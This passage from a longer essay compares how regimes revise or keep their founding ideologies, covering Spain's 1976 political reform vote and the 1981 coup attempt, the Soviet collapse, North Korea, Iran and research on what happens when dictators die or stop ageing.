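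Fernando Suárez, a law professor unrelated to the prime minister, replied for the committee in charge of the bill. He noted that Franco's own decree of 1967 had listed the 1958 law among the Fundamental Laws without giving it a higher rank. He accused Piñar of leaving out the clause of Article 10 on later laws, though Piñar had read it aloud. He argued that the National Council's check could apply only to ordinary laws, because otherwise every amendment to a Fundamental Law would be void. He added that no statute could harm the Principles if they really were unalterable by nature, just as the Cortes could not abolish the Pyrenees by decree. If Spaniards did alter them by voting, he reasoned, the Principles had never been unalterable.

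Fernando Suárez had the better case on the text of Article 10. He read "permanent and unalterable" as giving the Principles no more legal force than any other Fundamental Law had. But Piñar was surely right about what Franco had intended, and the joke about the Pyrenees did not answer his point about the oath. Suárez also claimed that the bill changed only one Principle, the one on representation. That is hard to believe, because the bill based all law on the will of the majority.

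Some five hundred politicians would make the decision, and many of them had reasons to prefer Fernando Suárez's reading. José María Fernández de la Vega, another opponent of the bill, saw this as the flaw in Franco's arrangements. He told the chamber that Franco had tied everything up against his enemies but not against "those of the oaths and the commitments", who were now undoing the knot.

### The vote and the referendum

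The government still had to win over Alianza Popular, a conservative alliance that Fraga and six other prominent Francoists had founded in October. Perhaps 180 members of the Cortes leaned towards it. Its leaders expected to win a free election and wanted first-past-the-post voting to make sure of it. On 17 November their spokesman, Cruz Martínez Esteruelas, threatened that he and others would abstain, which could have defeated the bill.

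The next morning ministers offered a compromise. They would keep proportional representation, but each province would be a constituency with a minimum number of seats, and small parties would have to pass a threshold. Ministers quietly checked that the opposition parties would tolerate these terms, and Alianza Popular accepted them. That evening 425 members voted for the bill, 59 voted against it and 13 abstained. With 497 present, it needed about 330 votes.

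The opposition parties had no part in writing the bill and asked their supporters to abstain in the referendum of 15 December. About 77 per cent of the electorate voted anyway, though only 54 per cent did in the Basque Country. Some 94 per cent of all votes cast, including blank and spoiled ballots, were in favour, or about 97 per cent of those marked yes or no. Sánchez Navarro adds that the conditions were not democratic, since the government pressured voters and dominated the media.

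### Why the members voted yes

The Cortes had never been a real parliament. Franco appointed some of its members, and others sat for town councils, professional bodies, the official trade union or the Movement. Heads of households and married women elected about a hundred more. Sánchez Navarro found that these family representatives, along with those from local government, were less likely than average to oppose the bill. Many were well known in their provinces and could hope to win an election. Opposition was stronger among members from the Movement and the official union, and among Franco's appointees, whose positions depended on the old system.

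Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez looked separately at 159 members who were career state employees. They reasoned that people with a secure job to return to could vote more freely.

| Profession | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil administration | 54 | 6 | 1 |
| University teaching | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Armed forces | 19 | 13 | 1 |
| Judges and prosecutors | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| School teaching | 6 | 2 | 0 |
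| Diplomatic service | 3 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that these members were slightly more supportive of reform than the chamber as a whole, by 82 per cent to 80. But the 80 per cent is a share of all 531 members, including 34 who were absent, whereas the table records every career employee as voting or abstaining. Among members present, 86 per cent voted yes, compared with 88 per cent of civilian state employees, so having a secure job seems to have made little difference.

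Age mattered more. None of the career employees under 55 voted against the bill. These members were children during the civil war or born after it.

Military members were the least willing to support the reform. Sánchez Navarro, using a narrower count of 28 military members, found that 13 voted no and 14 voted yes. Four of those 14 were ministers and another five were not in active service. The commanders had let the reform go ahead in September, but many senior officers would not vote for it.

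Between mid-October and early November, ministers met members of the Cortes individually and told them they would have a place in the new system. One senior official, José Manuel Otero Novas, took charge of about sixty members. On 9 August he had given Suárez a study of what to do if the Cortes obstructed the reform, and later plans included dissolving it and stretching the king's powers. Fernández-Miranda warned publicly that the government could end the extension under which the Cortes was still sitting.

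He also made the final vote an open roll call, so everyone would know who had dissented. Gonzalo Fernández de la Mora, a founder of Alianza Popular, voted yes in the chamber out of party discipline, then voted no by secret ballot in the referendum.

The government may have arranged some absences too. Ten members from the official union were on their way to a social security congress in Panama. Union members made up 27 per cent of the chamber but 56 per cent of those missing from the vote. Still, the bill passed with nearly a hundred votes to spare, so the trip did not decide the result.

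Ambition played a part. Dionisio Martín Sanz, an opponent, told his colleagues that while they talked about electoral systems, they were all wondering how to get back into parliament. They laughed and applauded. But Sánchez-Cuenca found that only 85 of the 531, or 16 per cent, stood in 1977 for either of the two serious parties of the right. Of the 31 who joined Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, 27 won seats. Alianza Popular ran 54, of whom 10 won. Martínez Esteruelas, who had fought hard over the voting system, was not elected.

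On this count, 37 members of Franco's last Cortes sat in the new parliament. Sánchez Navarro puts the number at about 80. The smaller figure seems to leave out senators whom the king appointed, including Fernández-Miranda, and the larger one may include people who had sat only in earlier Francoist parliaments. On either figure, most of those who voted yes did not return, though they could not have known that in November. Early polls had pointed to a huge majority for a united right, and some members probably gave up a sure seat because they overestimated their chances of winning another.

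### What protest can and can't explain

Outside the Cortes, workers had been striking and crowds had been demanding an amnesty for political prisoners. Sánchez-Cuenca measured this pressure using monthly data on the volume of strikes and a database of almost 2,000 demonstrations that he compiled with Paloma Aguilar. Protest was heaviest in the first three months of 1976. He argues that it divided the regime's politicians and made some reform unavoidable. But by the middle of March the government believed it could keep control of the streets, and the opposition was never strong enough to impose the clean break with Francoism it wanted.

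Sánchez-Cuenca therefore thinks that protest cannot explain the main puzzle of why the Cortes resisted Arias's timid reforms in the summer but accepted a much bolder one in November. Strikes, demonstrations and the economy changed little between June and November. He also rejects the political scientist Josep Colomer's theory that Suárez got his way by threatening to side with the opposition. Sánchez-Cuenca found no trace of such a threat, and the opposition was calling for a general strike at the time.

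His own answer is that the members were watching one another. Most had no fixed view and mainly wanted to avoid being in a discredited minority. Under Arias they had faced several bills, a divided cabinet and a king who had not committed himself. Suárez gave them one vote on one bill, which the king and the commanders supported, and party leaders signalled how to vote. Once enough members expected the bill to pass, the rest had good reason to vote for it too.

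Miguel Primo de Rivera, nephew of the Falange's founder, is his best example. In the spring he had complained that Arias's plan would send the National Council to "the gas chamber". In November he presented Suárez's bill to parliament and asked members to vote for it out of loyalty to the king.

To test the idea, Sánchez-Cuenca checked how members who voted in November had acted earlier: whether they had voted against the bills on associations and the Penal Code, and whether they had signed a hardliners' protest in May. He counts 269 members who backed reform throughout and 190 who had opposed it at least once but then supported Suárez's bill. The total, 459, is 34 more than the actual yes votes, apparently because he counted the 34 absent members as supporters. His conclusion still holds, because without the members who switched, the bill would have had at most 269 votes, well short of two-thirds.

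The converts resembled the steady reformers in age, length of service and the kind of seat they held, while the members who refused to support the bill differed from both groups. Sánchez-Cuenca takes this as a sign that the converts had changed their expectations rather than their convictions, though he admits the statistics are not conclusive. The same pattern would appear if ministers had simply persuaded the undecided members.

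Some members who opposed the Penal Code bill but later voted for the reform may not have changed their minds. The Cortes finally passed the bill in July, after a muddled procedure in which Suárez's new government abstained on a key clause. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez think many lawyers voted against it because of these irregularities. Of the 44 career employees who opposed the bill, 21 voted for the reform in November.

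Protest may also have mattered more in the autumn than Sánchez-Cuenca allows. The general strike of 12 November, four days before the debate, was the largest mobilisation of workers since Franco's death, though it came nowhere near paralysing the country. He himself writes that many Francoists feared a second failed reform would bring the opposition's clean break closer. If so, members were taking protest into account even in months when it did not grow.

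### The Communist Party, the amnesty and the constitution

The Communist Party was the regime's oldest enemy, and most officers considered its return intolerable. In January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a Madrid law office linked to the party. The Communists responded with a huge, orderly funeral, which made it harder to present them as a threat to public order. Suárez legalised the party on 9 April, Easter Saturday, when much of the political class was on holiday. The navy minister resigned, and the army's senior generals declared their disgust but accepted the decision. Within a week, the Communists accepted the monarchy and the national flag.

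Some members of the Cortes felt cheated. Arias, who had voted for the reform, said he had trusted, "like so many others", in the assurances the chamber had received. The legalisation prompted him to stand for the Senate, and he lost.

In the election of 15 June, Suárez's party came first and the Socialists a strong second. Alianza Popular won only 16 of the 350 seats in Congress. The left and the right had almost the same number of votes, and Sánchez-Cuenca dates the Spanish consensus from this result. He argues that the regime had made the changes alone until then, but that afterwards neither side could write the rules without the other.

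They agreed on an amnesty that October, by 296 votes to 2 in Congress, with 18 abstentions. Suárez's government had pardoned political offenders in July 1976, but not those who had harmed people or put lives at risk. The new law covered political killings too. It also protected officials and police who had violated people's rights under Franco, and Spanish courts have relied on it ever since to turn away torture cases. Marcelino Camacho, a Communist trade unionist who had spent years in Franco's prisons, spoke in its favour. The amnesty can't explain the vote of November 1976, because no law had yet promised Franco's officials this protection.

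The committee of seven that then drafted the constitution included a Communist and Fraga, who had been one of Franco's ministers. Congress approved the text in October 1978 by 325 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions. In the December referendum, about 88 per cent of valid votes were in favour, on a turnout of 67 per cent.

### The coup attempt of 1981

Because the transition had been made through Franco's own laws, his officers had kept their posts. By early 1981 Basque separatists were killing soldiers and police, the economy was in trouble, and Suárez had resigned. On 23 February, as Congress was voting on his successor, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the chamber and held the deputies at gunpoint. Gutiérrez Mellado, aged 68, walked up to the gunmen and ordered them to put down their weapons. When they fired at the ceiling, he, Suárez and the Communist leader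 Santiago Carrillo were among the few who did not dive for cover.

General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. General Alfonso Armada, a former secretary to the king, hoped to head an emergency government. The plotters told other commanders that Juan Carlos was behind them. The king spent the evening phoning the regional commanders to deny it, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. Tejero surrendered the next day, and no one died in the coup attempt.

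Several commanders had waited to hear from the king before deciding what to do. They obeyed him partly because Franco had made him their commander, so the loyalty to the king that Franco demanded in his will now protected the constitution that had replaced his laws. Spaniards still argue about whether Juan Carlos had earlier encouraged Armada and why he took nearly seven hours to speak in public. Courts sentenced the three leading plotters to thirty years in prison. In October 1982 the Socialists, a party Franco had outlawed, won an absolute majority and took office without incident.

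## Regimes that refused to revise, or collapsed when they tried

China, Japan, the Catholic Church and Spain all revised their ideologies. Studying these four more closely can't show whether anything else they have in common caused the revisions, because it might be just as common among regimes that never revised anything. For example, North Korea has had famine and persecution, as China did before its reforms, but its ruling family has not made similar reforms, so such disasters don't always force rulers to reconsider.

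The political scientist Barbara Geddes made this problem well known in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (1990). She retested three respected studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and each time the conclusions changed. One study's argument was that suppressing trade unions helps a poor country grow, based on South Korea, Taiwan and other fast-growing economies where governments had done so. Geddes found no such link among developing countries in general. Collier and Mahoney add in *Insights and Pitfalls* that the problem affects even researchers who don't care whether their findings apply to other cases.

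The obvious remedy is to look at regimes where revision failed or never happened. The Soviet Union tried to revise its ideology and collapsed. North Korea and Iran have kept the core of their ideologies through crises that might have been expected to break them. These three cases are also hand-picked, so they can cast doubt on a proposed cause but can't prove one.

### The Soviet Union, 1985–91

Three elderly Soviet leaders died within twenty-eight months before the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, in March 1985. He inherited a stagnant economy and a war in Afghanistan. His first measures were conventional. He campaigned against drinking, which cost the treasury much tax revenue, and invested more in machinery. A 1987 law gave the managers of state firms more freedom but left prices fixed, so managers raised wages and shortages got worse. In 1988 he legalised cooperatives, which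 were in effect private businesses.

He also relaxed censorship, partly to put pressure on officials who were obstructing him. In December 1986 he telephoned the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, and told him he could come home from internal exile. In 1988 Gorbachev cut back the party secretariat, the office that kept local party bosses in line, and won approval for a new parliament. Voters chose two-thirds of its members in March 1989 and rejected dozens of senior party officials, some of whom ran unopposed.

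Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe later that year, and Gorbachev sent no troops to save them. In March 1990 the new parliament deleted the party's guaranteed "leading role" from the constitution and elected him president. In August 1991 his vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and security chief detained him in Crimea, hoping to stop a treaty that would have given much of his government's power to the republics. Their coup collapsed within three days, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, suspended the Communist Party. Ukrainians voted for independence in December, and the Soviet Union was dissolved by the end of the year.

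Gorbachev reinterpreted the founding texts by presenting his reforms as a return to Lenin, who had let private trade revive in the 1920s, and treating Stalin as having gone astray. Deng had protected Mao in much the same way, but Deng controlled the press. After Gorbachev gave up that control, writers moved on from Stalin's crimes to Lenin's. In 1989 a leading Soviet magazine serialised Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, which traces the labour camps back to Lenin's rule.

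The most popular explanation for the collapse, that Gorbachev reformed in the wrong order, is only partly right. China freed farming and trade while keeping politics closed, whereas Gorbachev let his critics organise before the reforms had made anyone better off. But he did start with the economy. The historian Chris Miller argues that Soviet reformers studied China closely and that farm and industrial lobbies blocked them. Gorbachev turned to political reform partly in response to those lobbies. He also knew that party colleagues had deposed an earlier reformer, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964. Nor could he repeat China's easiest gain, which came from breaking up collective farms. About seven in ten Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, compared with roughly one in five in the Soviet Union, where farm workers had wages and pensions to lose if the collectives broke up.

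The political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan make the argument more precisely, based on the order of elections. Spain held its first free national election before it elected regional parliaments, so the national government had a mandate before any region did. The Soviet Union held its most open elections in the republics, in 1990. Yeltsin and other leaders of the republics could then claim that voters had chosen them, which Gorbachev never could.

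A related argument concerns the federal structure. The Soviet Union consisted of fifteen republics, each with its own government and a constitutional right to secede, which was meaningless while one disciplined party ran them all. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that by weakening the party, Gorbachev turned a unitary state into a voluntary league without quite realizing it. Valerie Bunce, another political scientist, points out that all three communist federations in Europe (the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia) broke apart, while none of the other communist states there did. But federalism explains the end of the country better than the end of communist rule, since communists also lost power in Poland and Hungary, which had no republics to secede.

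Other writers attribute the collapse to a loss of will to repress. In the blog post *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Gorbachev did not realise the danger until only mass murder could have saved the regime, and that he was too squeamish for that. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) provides better evidence, citing an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze. The study found that the Soviet authorities' use of large-scale force against protests dropped sharply in the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died off. Levitsky and Way argue that this was partly why Soviet leaders struggled to get the armed services to crack down on protest twenty years later.

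Soviet troops still killed about twenty people in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than a hundred in Baku in January 1990, and fourteen in Vilnius in January 1991. But each time the government failed to follow through. After Tbilisi, the new parliament investigated and blamed the generals, so officers learned that obeying such orders could ruin them. More force would probably have kept the party in power longer, as it did in Beijing. But it would not have saved the revision, because Gorbachev wanted a freer socialism and could hardly have imposed one by force.

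These explanations are hard to weigh separately. The order of reforms gave the republics elected leaders, the constitution gave those leaders a legal way to secede, and the army was reluctant to remove them. In Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, however, the communist party bosses dropped communism, renamed their parties and stayed in power as presidents.

### North Korea: a dynasty that edits its creed

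Kim Il Sung, whom the Soviet occupation authorities had promoted, led North Korea from its foundation in 1948 until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il succeeded him, and his grandson Kim Jong Un took over in 2011. These two successions suggest that a change of leader is not enough to bring about revision.

Soviet aid to North Korea ended in 1991, and the state's food rationing broke down soon afterwards. The famine that followed probably killed between 600,000 and a million people, though some estimates are much higher. The survivors lived by trading in illegal markets. The Kims tolerated these markets when they had to but never gave them a secure place in the doctrine, whereas China's leaders had eventually declared household farming socialist. In 2009 the government replaced the currency and limited how much old money people could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings.

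Still, North Korea's ideology, which centers on *juche* (usually translated as self-reliance), has changed more than its reputation suggests. The government dropped Marxism-Leninism from the constitution in 1992 and the word "communism" in 2009. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un renounced peaceful reunification with South Korea, which his father and grandfather had treated as a sacred duty, and had the monument to it in Pyongyang demolished. This counts as a real revision because reunification had been a constitutional goal, and Kim, a third-generation heir, made it without visible opposition.

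The Kim family has never revised its own right to rule. Since 1974 North Koreans have had to memorise ten principles of loyalty to the leader, and a version issued in 2013 extended that loyalty to the Kim bloodline. Kim Jong Un has plenty of power to reinterpret the ideology, but his claim to that power rests on descent. Deng's own record in the revolution allowed him to say that Mao had been wrong, but if Kim said the same of his grandfather, he would undermine his own claim to rule.

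He is also the only person who could safely say it. After senior colleagues criticised Kim Il Sung in August 1956, he purged them and many of their followers. In 2013 Kim Jong Un executed his uncle Jang Song Thaek, who had run economic projects with China. North Korea has no equivalent of Murray or of China's purged veterans waiting with an alternative.

Caplan argues in *What the Future Holds* that succession is the key to a totalitarian regime's survival, and that competition with freer countries makes succession risky. To keep up with its rivals, a regime has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, which may demoralise them. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, yet in 2020 his government introduced penalties up to death for distributing South Korean films and music. Foreign ideas may matter less than what a ruler stands to lose by adopting them. North Korea's nearest model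 for reform is South Korea, and its officials saw what happened to their East German counterparts when the richer West Germany absorbed East Germany in 1990. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, thinks fear of the same fate explains most of the elite's resistance to reform.

The Kim dynasty also fits poorly with Caplan's view that hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they did not have to fight for it. One of his readers had suggested the opposite, that a family can choose and train an equally brutal heir. The Kims fit that theory better, though one family is weak evidence for it.

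### Iran: a third Supreme Leader and the same doctrine

Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led Iran's 1979 revolution, taught that a senior Islamic jurist should govern the state. The constitution turned this into the office of Supreme Leader, whose holder is chosen by an elected body of clerics called the Assembly of Experts. Many Shia scholars disagreed with Khomeini, and some still do. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, in Iraq, has great influence but holds no office of state. Shia Islam has therefore always had an alternative to clerical government.

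Iran's leaders have reinterpreted doctrine boldly when it helped them keep this system. In January 1988 Khomeini ruled that the interests of the Islamic state could override even prayer and fasting. The next year he dismissed his chosen successor, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, who had protested against the mass execution of political prisoners. After Khomeini died that June, the Assembly of Experts chose Ali Khamenei, who lacked the religious rank that the constitution required. An amendment removed the requirement a few weeks later.

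Reformers in Iran tried to bring change through the elected institutions. Mohammad Khatami won the presidency by a landslide in 1997 on a promise of greater freedom, and his allies won parliament in 2000. But the Guardian Council, half of whose members the Supreme Leader appoints, vetoed their bills and barred about eighty sitting deputies from the 2004 election. The government put down mass protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022. After the 2022 protests, many women in the cities stopped covering their hair, and in 2024 the authorities shelved a harsher dress law but kept the existing one. Like North Korea's market traders, these women changed what the state tolerated but not its doctrine.

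American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader a week later, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). The Assembly of Experts chose him, but perhaps not freely. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) reports that figures from the Revolutionary Guards, the force created to defend the revolution, pressed Assembly members to pick Mojtaba and threatened some of them and their families.

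The new leader has shown no sign of revising his father's confrontational ideology. By June he had repeated it in about a dozen written messages, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report. It is less clear how much power he has. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions. In August several veteran Guards commanders took over the top security posts. Sleiman treats them as the new centre of decision-making, while *伊朗高层换血，革命卫队更强势了？* (2026), a report by 凤凰卫视 (Phoenix TV), interprets the change as the new leader rebuilding his base with his father's old allies. It notes that the security chief who lost his job also came from the Guards.

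On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, admitted that he had still not met the Supreme Leader, who has yet to appear in public. According to Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), he said this did not matter because the system was built on "institutions and not individuals". He has an interest in saying so, but so far events support him. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *New Data Set*, found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought down the regime. They used Iran as an example of how two leaders can rule under the same basic rules, and it now has a third leader.

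The Islamic Republic has, however, weakened its founding commitment against hereditary rule. The revolutionaries of 1979 overthrew a hereditary monarchy, which Khomeini had called un-Islamic, but the republic's leadership has now passed from father to son. Its leaders have not announced any change of doctrine to account for this, though nine months of war and its aftermath is a short time to expect one. China's leaders took more than two years after Mao's death to drop class struggle as the party's main task.

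### Long-lived rulers and shorter-lived creeds

Levitsky and Way's main finding is that autocracies born of violent social revolution last longer than others, which might seem to settle the matter against revising a founding ideology. They identify twenty such regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900, including the Soviet Union, China and Iran. In each, outsiders overthrew the government, the old state collapsed and the new rulers set about remaking society by force. They estimate that 71 per cent of these regimes lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others. In any given year, revolutionary regimes were barely a fifth as likely to break down as the others. The statistics build on *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years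 for revolutionary regimes and 15 for the others.

Their explanation starts with the recklessness of new revolutionary governments, which attack powerful interests at home and abroad. Seventeen of the twenty were soon in a civil or foreign war. Some of these wars destroyed the regime, but the governments that survived came out with a united elite, a loyal army and few organised rivals.

Twenty regimes is a small sample, and the 71 per cent figure depends on which of them are counted. The dates in Levitsky and Way's list reproduce it if Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, where revolutionary governments lasted only a few months, are left out. Including them lowers it to about 64 per cent. Leaving them out is defensible, because the comparison group also omits governments that lasted less than a year, and the gap between the groups is enormous either way. Levitsky and Way admit that some unknown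 factor might produce both revolutions and durable regimes. They think this unlikely, since revolutions happen where states are weak, and a weak state ought to make the next regime fragile. Regimes can also last a long time without a revolution, as North Korea's has. It is not on their list, presumably because a foreign army installed its government.

The figures measure how long a group stays in power, whatever it believes. Thirteen of Levitsky and Way's twenty regimes have now lasted thirty years, including Eritrea and Rwanda, which reached that point after the book came out. At least five of the thirteen gave up something central to their creed while still in power. China and Vietnam introduced markets. In 1992, Mexico's ruling party ended the redistribution of land, one of the revolution's great promises. Mozambique's ruling party gave up Marxism-Leninism in 1989, and Angola's did so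 in 1990. Levitsky and Way count each of these five as one continuous regime. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Levitsky says that such regimes can live with private business for close to a century.

Levitsky and Way argue that ideology matters most at the beginning, when it makes leaders reckless enough to start the fights that later strengthen them. Afterwards, they say, ambition and patronage gradually replace belief and fear in holding the elite together. Such a party may find its doctrine easier to change, but it may also have less to hold it together if the change goes wrong. Deng revised doctrine while men who had fought beside him still ran the army, whereas Gorbachev, born fourteen years after the revolution, had no such allies.

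### Seven cases and six conditions

The table compares the four revisions with the three contrary cases. "Protected dissent" means that critics survived in or near the regime with an alternative to offer. "Terms for the losers" means that people who stood to lose from the change had some assurance about their lives, careers or incomes.

| Case | New leader | Visible failure | Outside model | Protected dissent | Means of reinterpretation | Terms for the losers |
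|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China after Mao | Yes | Yes: Cultural Revolution | Yes: Japan, Western Europe, Yugoslavia | Partly: purged officials survived | Yes: "seek truth from facts" | Mostly: Hua demoted, not jailed |
| Meiji Japan | Yes: new emperor and ruling group | Yes: naval defeats | Yes: the West | Partly: domains sheltered the shogun's critics | Yes: "restoration" | Partly: bonds and some jobs |
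| Second Vatican Council | Yes: John XXIII | No acute crisis | Yes: the United States | Partly: Murray silenced but kept his post | Yes: development of doctrine | Yes: the minority kept their offices |
| Spain after Franco | Yes | Partly: strikes, recession | Yes: Western Europe | Partly: moderates inside, illegal parties outside | Yes: Article 10 | Yes: posts kept, chance of election |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Yes: stagnation, Afghanistan | Yes: the West | Yes, from 1986 | Yes: return to Lenin | No settled terms |
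| North Korea | Yes, twice | Yes: famine | Present but feared | No | Yes, for the ruler alone | No |
| Iran | Yes, twice | Yes: protest, war | Present but rejected | Partly: reformists in office, then excluded | Yes, under the leader's control | No |

Every case in the table had a new leader and some means of reinterpretation, so neither can explain why some regimes revised and others did not, though either might still be necessary. Visible failure is an even weaker explanation, because all three contrary cases had it and the Church, which did revise, did not. Protected dissent was only partial in all four successes and was greatest in the Soviet Union, which collapsed.

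The last column separates the successes from the contrary cases most neatly, but it is suspect because it is easy to call terms adequate after the losers have accepted them. Japan is rated "partly" even though thousands of samurai found their terms so inadequate that they went to war. The Soviet entry is also debatable, since many officials did very well by taking over state property as the system fell apart, though their terms for helping to reform it were poor.

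The contrary cases also failed in different ways. The Soviet Union had five of the six conditions and began a revision, so those five may be enough to start one but not to survive it. North Korea and Iran each lack several conditions, so it is impossible to tell which absence mattered. Six conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. But there are many more cases for the first column, because dictators often die in office.

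## Founders die and successors reinterpret them: could AI prevent both?

Between 1946 and 2012, 79 autocrats died in office of natural causes, and in most of their countries very little changed afterwards. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2016) concludes that most changes of leader give a regime's opponents an opening, but that a death in office does not. Their article for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, reports that the regime was intact the following year in 87 per cent of cases and still in power five years later in 76 per cent. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent.

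Some sources give 92 per cent for these deaths instead of 87 per cent, a difference of about four regimes. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes every regime that outlived its leader, even a few that fell within months, while the lower one includes only those that lasted through the following year. The lower figure is safer to use because it has a time limit.

Successions are usually calm because the people around a dictator who dies of natural causes had chosen not to overthrow him, and they keep their privileges by agreeing quickly on a successor. Coups took place in the year of the death in only 6 per cent of cases. Regimes built around one man, without a strong party or army, collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for other regimes.

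Islam Karimov, who had ruled Uzbekistan since independence, died in September 2016. Under the constitution the chairman of the senate should have taken over, but the elite installed the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. Two months later Kendall-Taylor and Frantz described the result as unremarkable, which was fair at the time. But within two years the same elite was governing differently. Mirziyoyev had floated the currency, released some political prisoners and dismissed the country's feared security chief.

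A leader's death seldom topples a regime, but it can free the regime to change course. The statistics miss such changes because they measure whether the ruling group and its rules survived, not what the group believed. China after Mao counts as stable, although the party had abandoned class struggle within twenty-seven months of his death.

### Same regime, different policies

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) provides evidence for that second effect by examining 57 national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

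Growth varies from year to year even when no leader dies, so the test has to allow for chance. For each death, Jones and Olken subtracted average growth in the *T* years before it from average growth in the *T* years after. If a country's annual growth normally has variance σ², chance alone gives this difference a variance of 2σ²/*T*. They divided the square of each difference by 2σ²/*T* and averaged the results. If leaders had no effect on growth, this average should be about 1.

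It was reliably higher. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The effect came from autocracies, especially those with no parties or legislature to constrain the ruler. When democratic leaders died, growth did not change detectably. Monetary policy also shifted after leaders' deaths, while the evidence on trade and government spending was ambiguous. Because the test squares the differences, it can show that successors differ from the leaders who died but not whether they are better.

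The same economists, Jones and Olken, later compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones, since luck often decides the outcome. *Hit or Miss*, which covers attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, finds that killing an autocrat leads on average to a sustained move towards democracy. This seems to contradict Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, but they compare deaths with coups and revolts, whose organisers are trying to change who rules, while Jones and Olken compare autocrats who were killed with autocrats who survived. Judging what an ageless dictator would mean for a country requires the second comparison, though an assassination may well disrupt a regime in ways that a long illness doesn't.

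Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, explains why the change so often comes only after the leader leaves. He lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000 (in 1990 prices). While they ruled, their countries' scores on a 21-point democracy scale fell slightly on average. In the ten years after they left, 16 of the 21 countries became more democratic, and the average gain was 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 for undemocratic countries generally.

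That list needs careful reading because it includes Hitler, whose departure was not really a succession, and three communist leaders whose countries all democratised in the same wave of 1989. Only four of the 21 died of natural causes in office: Franco, Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan, Leonid Brezhnev and Hafez al-Assad of Syria. All four countries scored higher ten years later, but Syria gained only 2 points.

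Treisman's wider data are stronger evidence. Using observations of undemocratic countries at ten-year intervals since 1875, he estimates how much democracy increases in the long run when income is multiplied by about 2.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increase was 0.17 where the leader had recently left and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, where the leader had stayed. He attributes this partly to selection, because reform-minded autocrats tend either to democratise or to lose power early, so those who last are mostly determined reactionaries. Autocrats also become less active after their first year, and are then less likely to reform, amend the constitution or start a war.

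A contributor to the discussion in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests another kind of selection. A founding dictator gets rid of everyone almost as ruthless as himself, so whoever is left to succeed him will be milder. The idea fits Mao and Deng but not Lenin and Stalin.

New leaders may also want change and fail to get it. When Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria in 2000, he relaxed controls on the press and released political prisoners, but his father's old associates blocked much of what he tried. In other cases, no reformer is ready to take over. Torigian, who doubts that rival programmes decided China's power struggles, tells Democracy Paradox that officials were mostly trying to avoid displeasing a leader whose wishes were hard to guess. When such a leader dies, the regime's direction depends on who happens to win the succession.

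These studies measure growth, monetary policy and democracy scores, which are only proxies for ideology. A regime can change any of them without changing its founding commitments. But the studies do suggest that autocracies have pending changes, and that the leader is often the one blocking them.

### What ending old age would change

If regimes revise their ideology because their founders die, a cure for ageing might prevent revision. Bryan Caplan writes in *What the Future Holds* that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, he said there was an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling if he had not aged. His main evidence is how fast policy changed after Stalin died on 5 March 1953. By early April, Stalin's heirs had announced an amnesty that freed about a million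 prisoners, and had dropped a fabricated case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors. Caplan says that anyone who had suggested such changes a few weeks earlier would have been shot.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, is much less worried. He used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's risk of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he reports that the average dictator would then last only four years longer than the current average of about twelve. The risk of losing power is high at first, falls as the ruler eliminates his rivals, and slowly rises again later, but most dictators lose power to the people around them well before they would die of old age.

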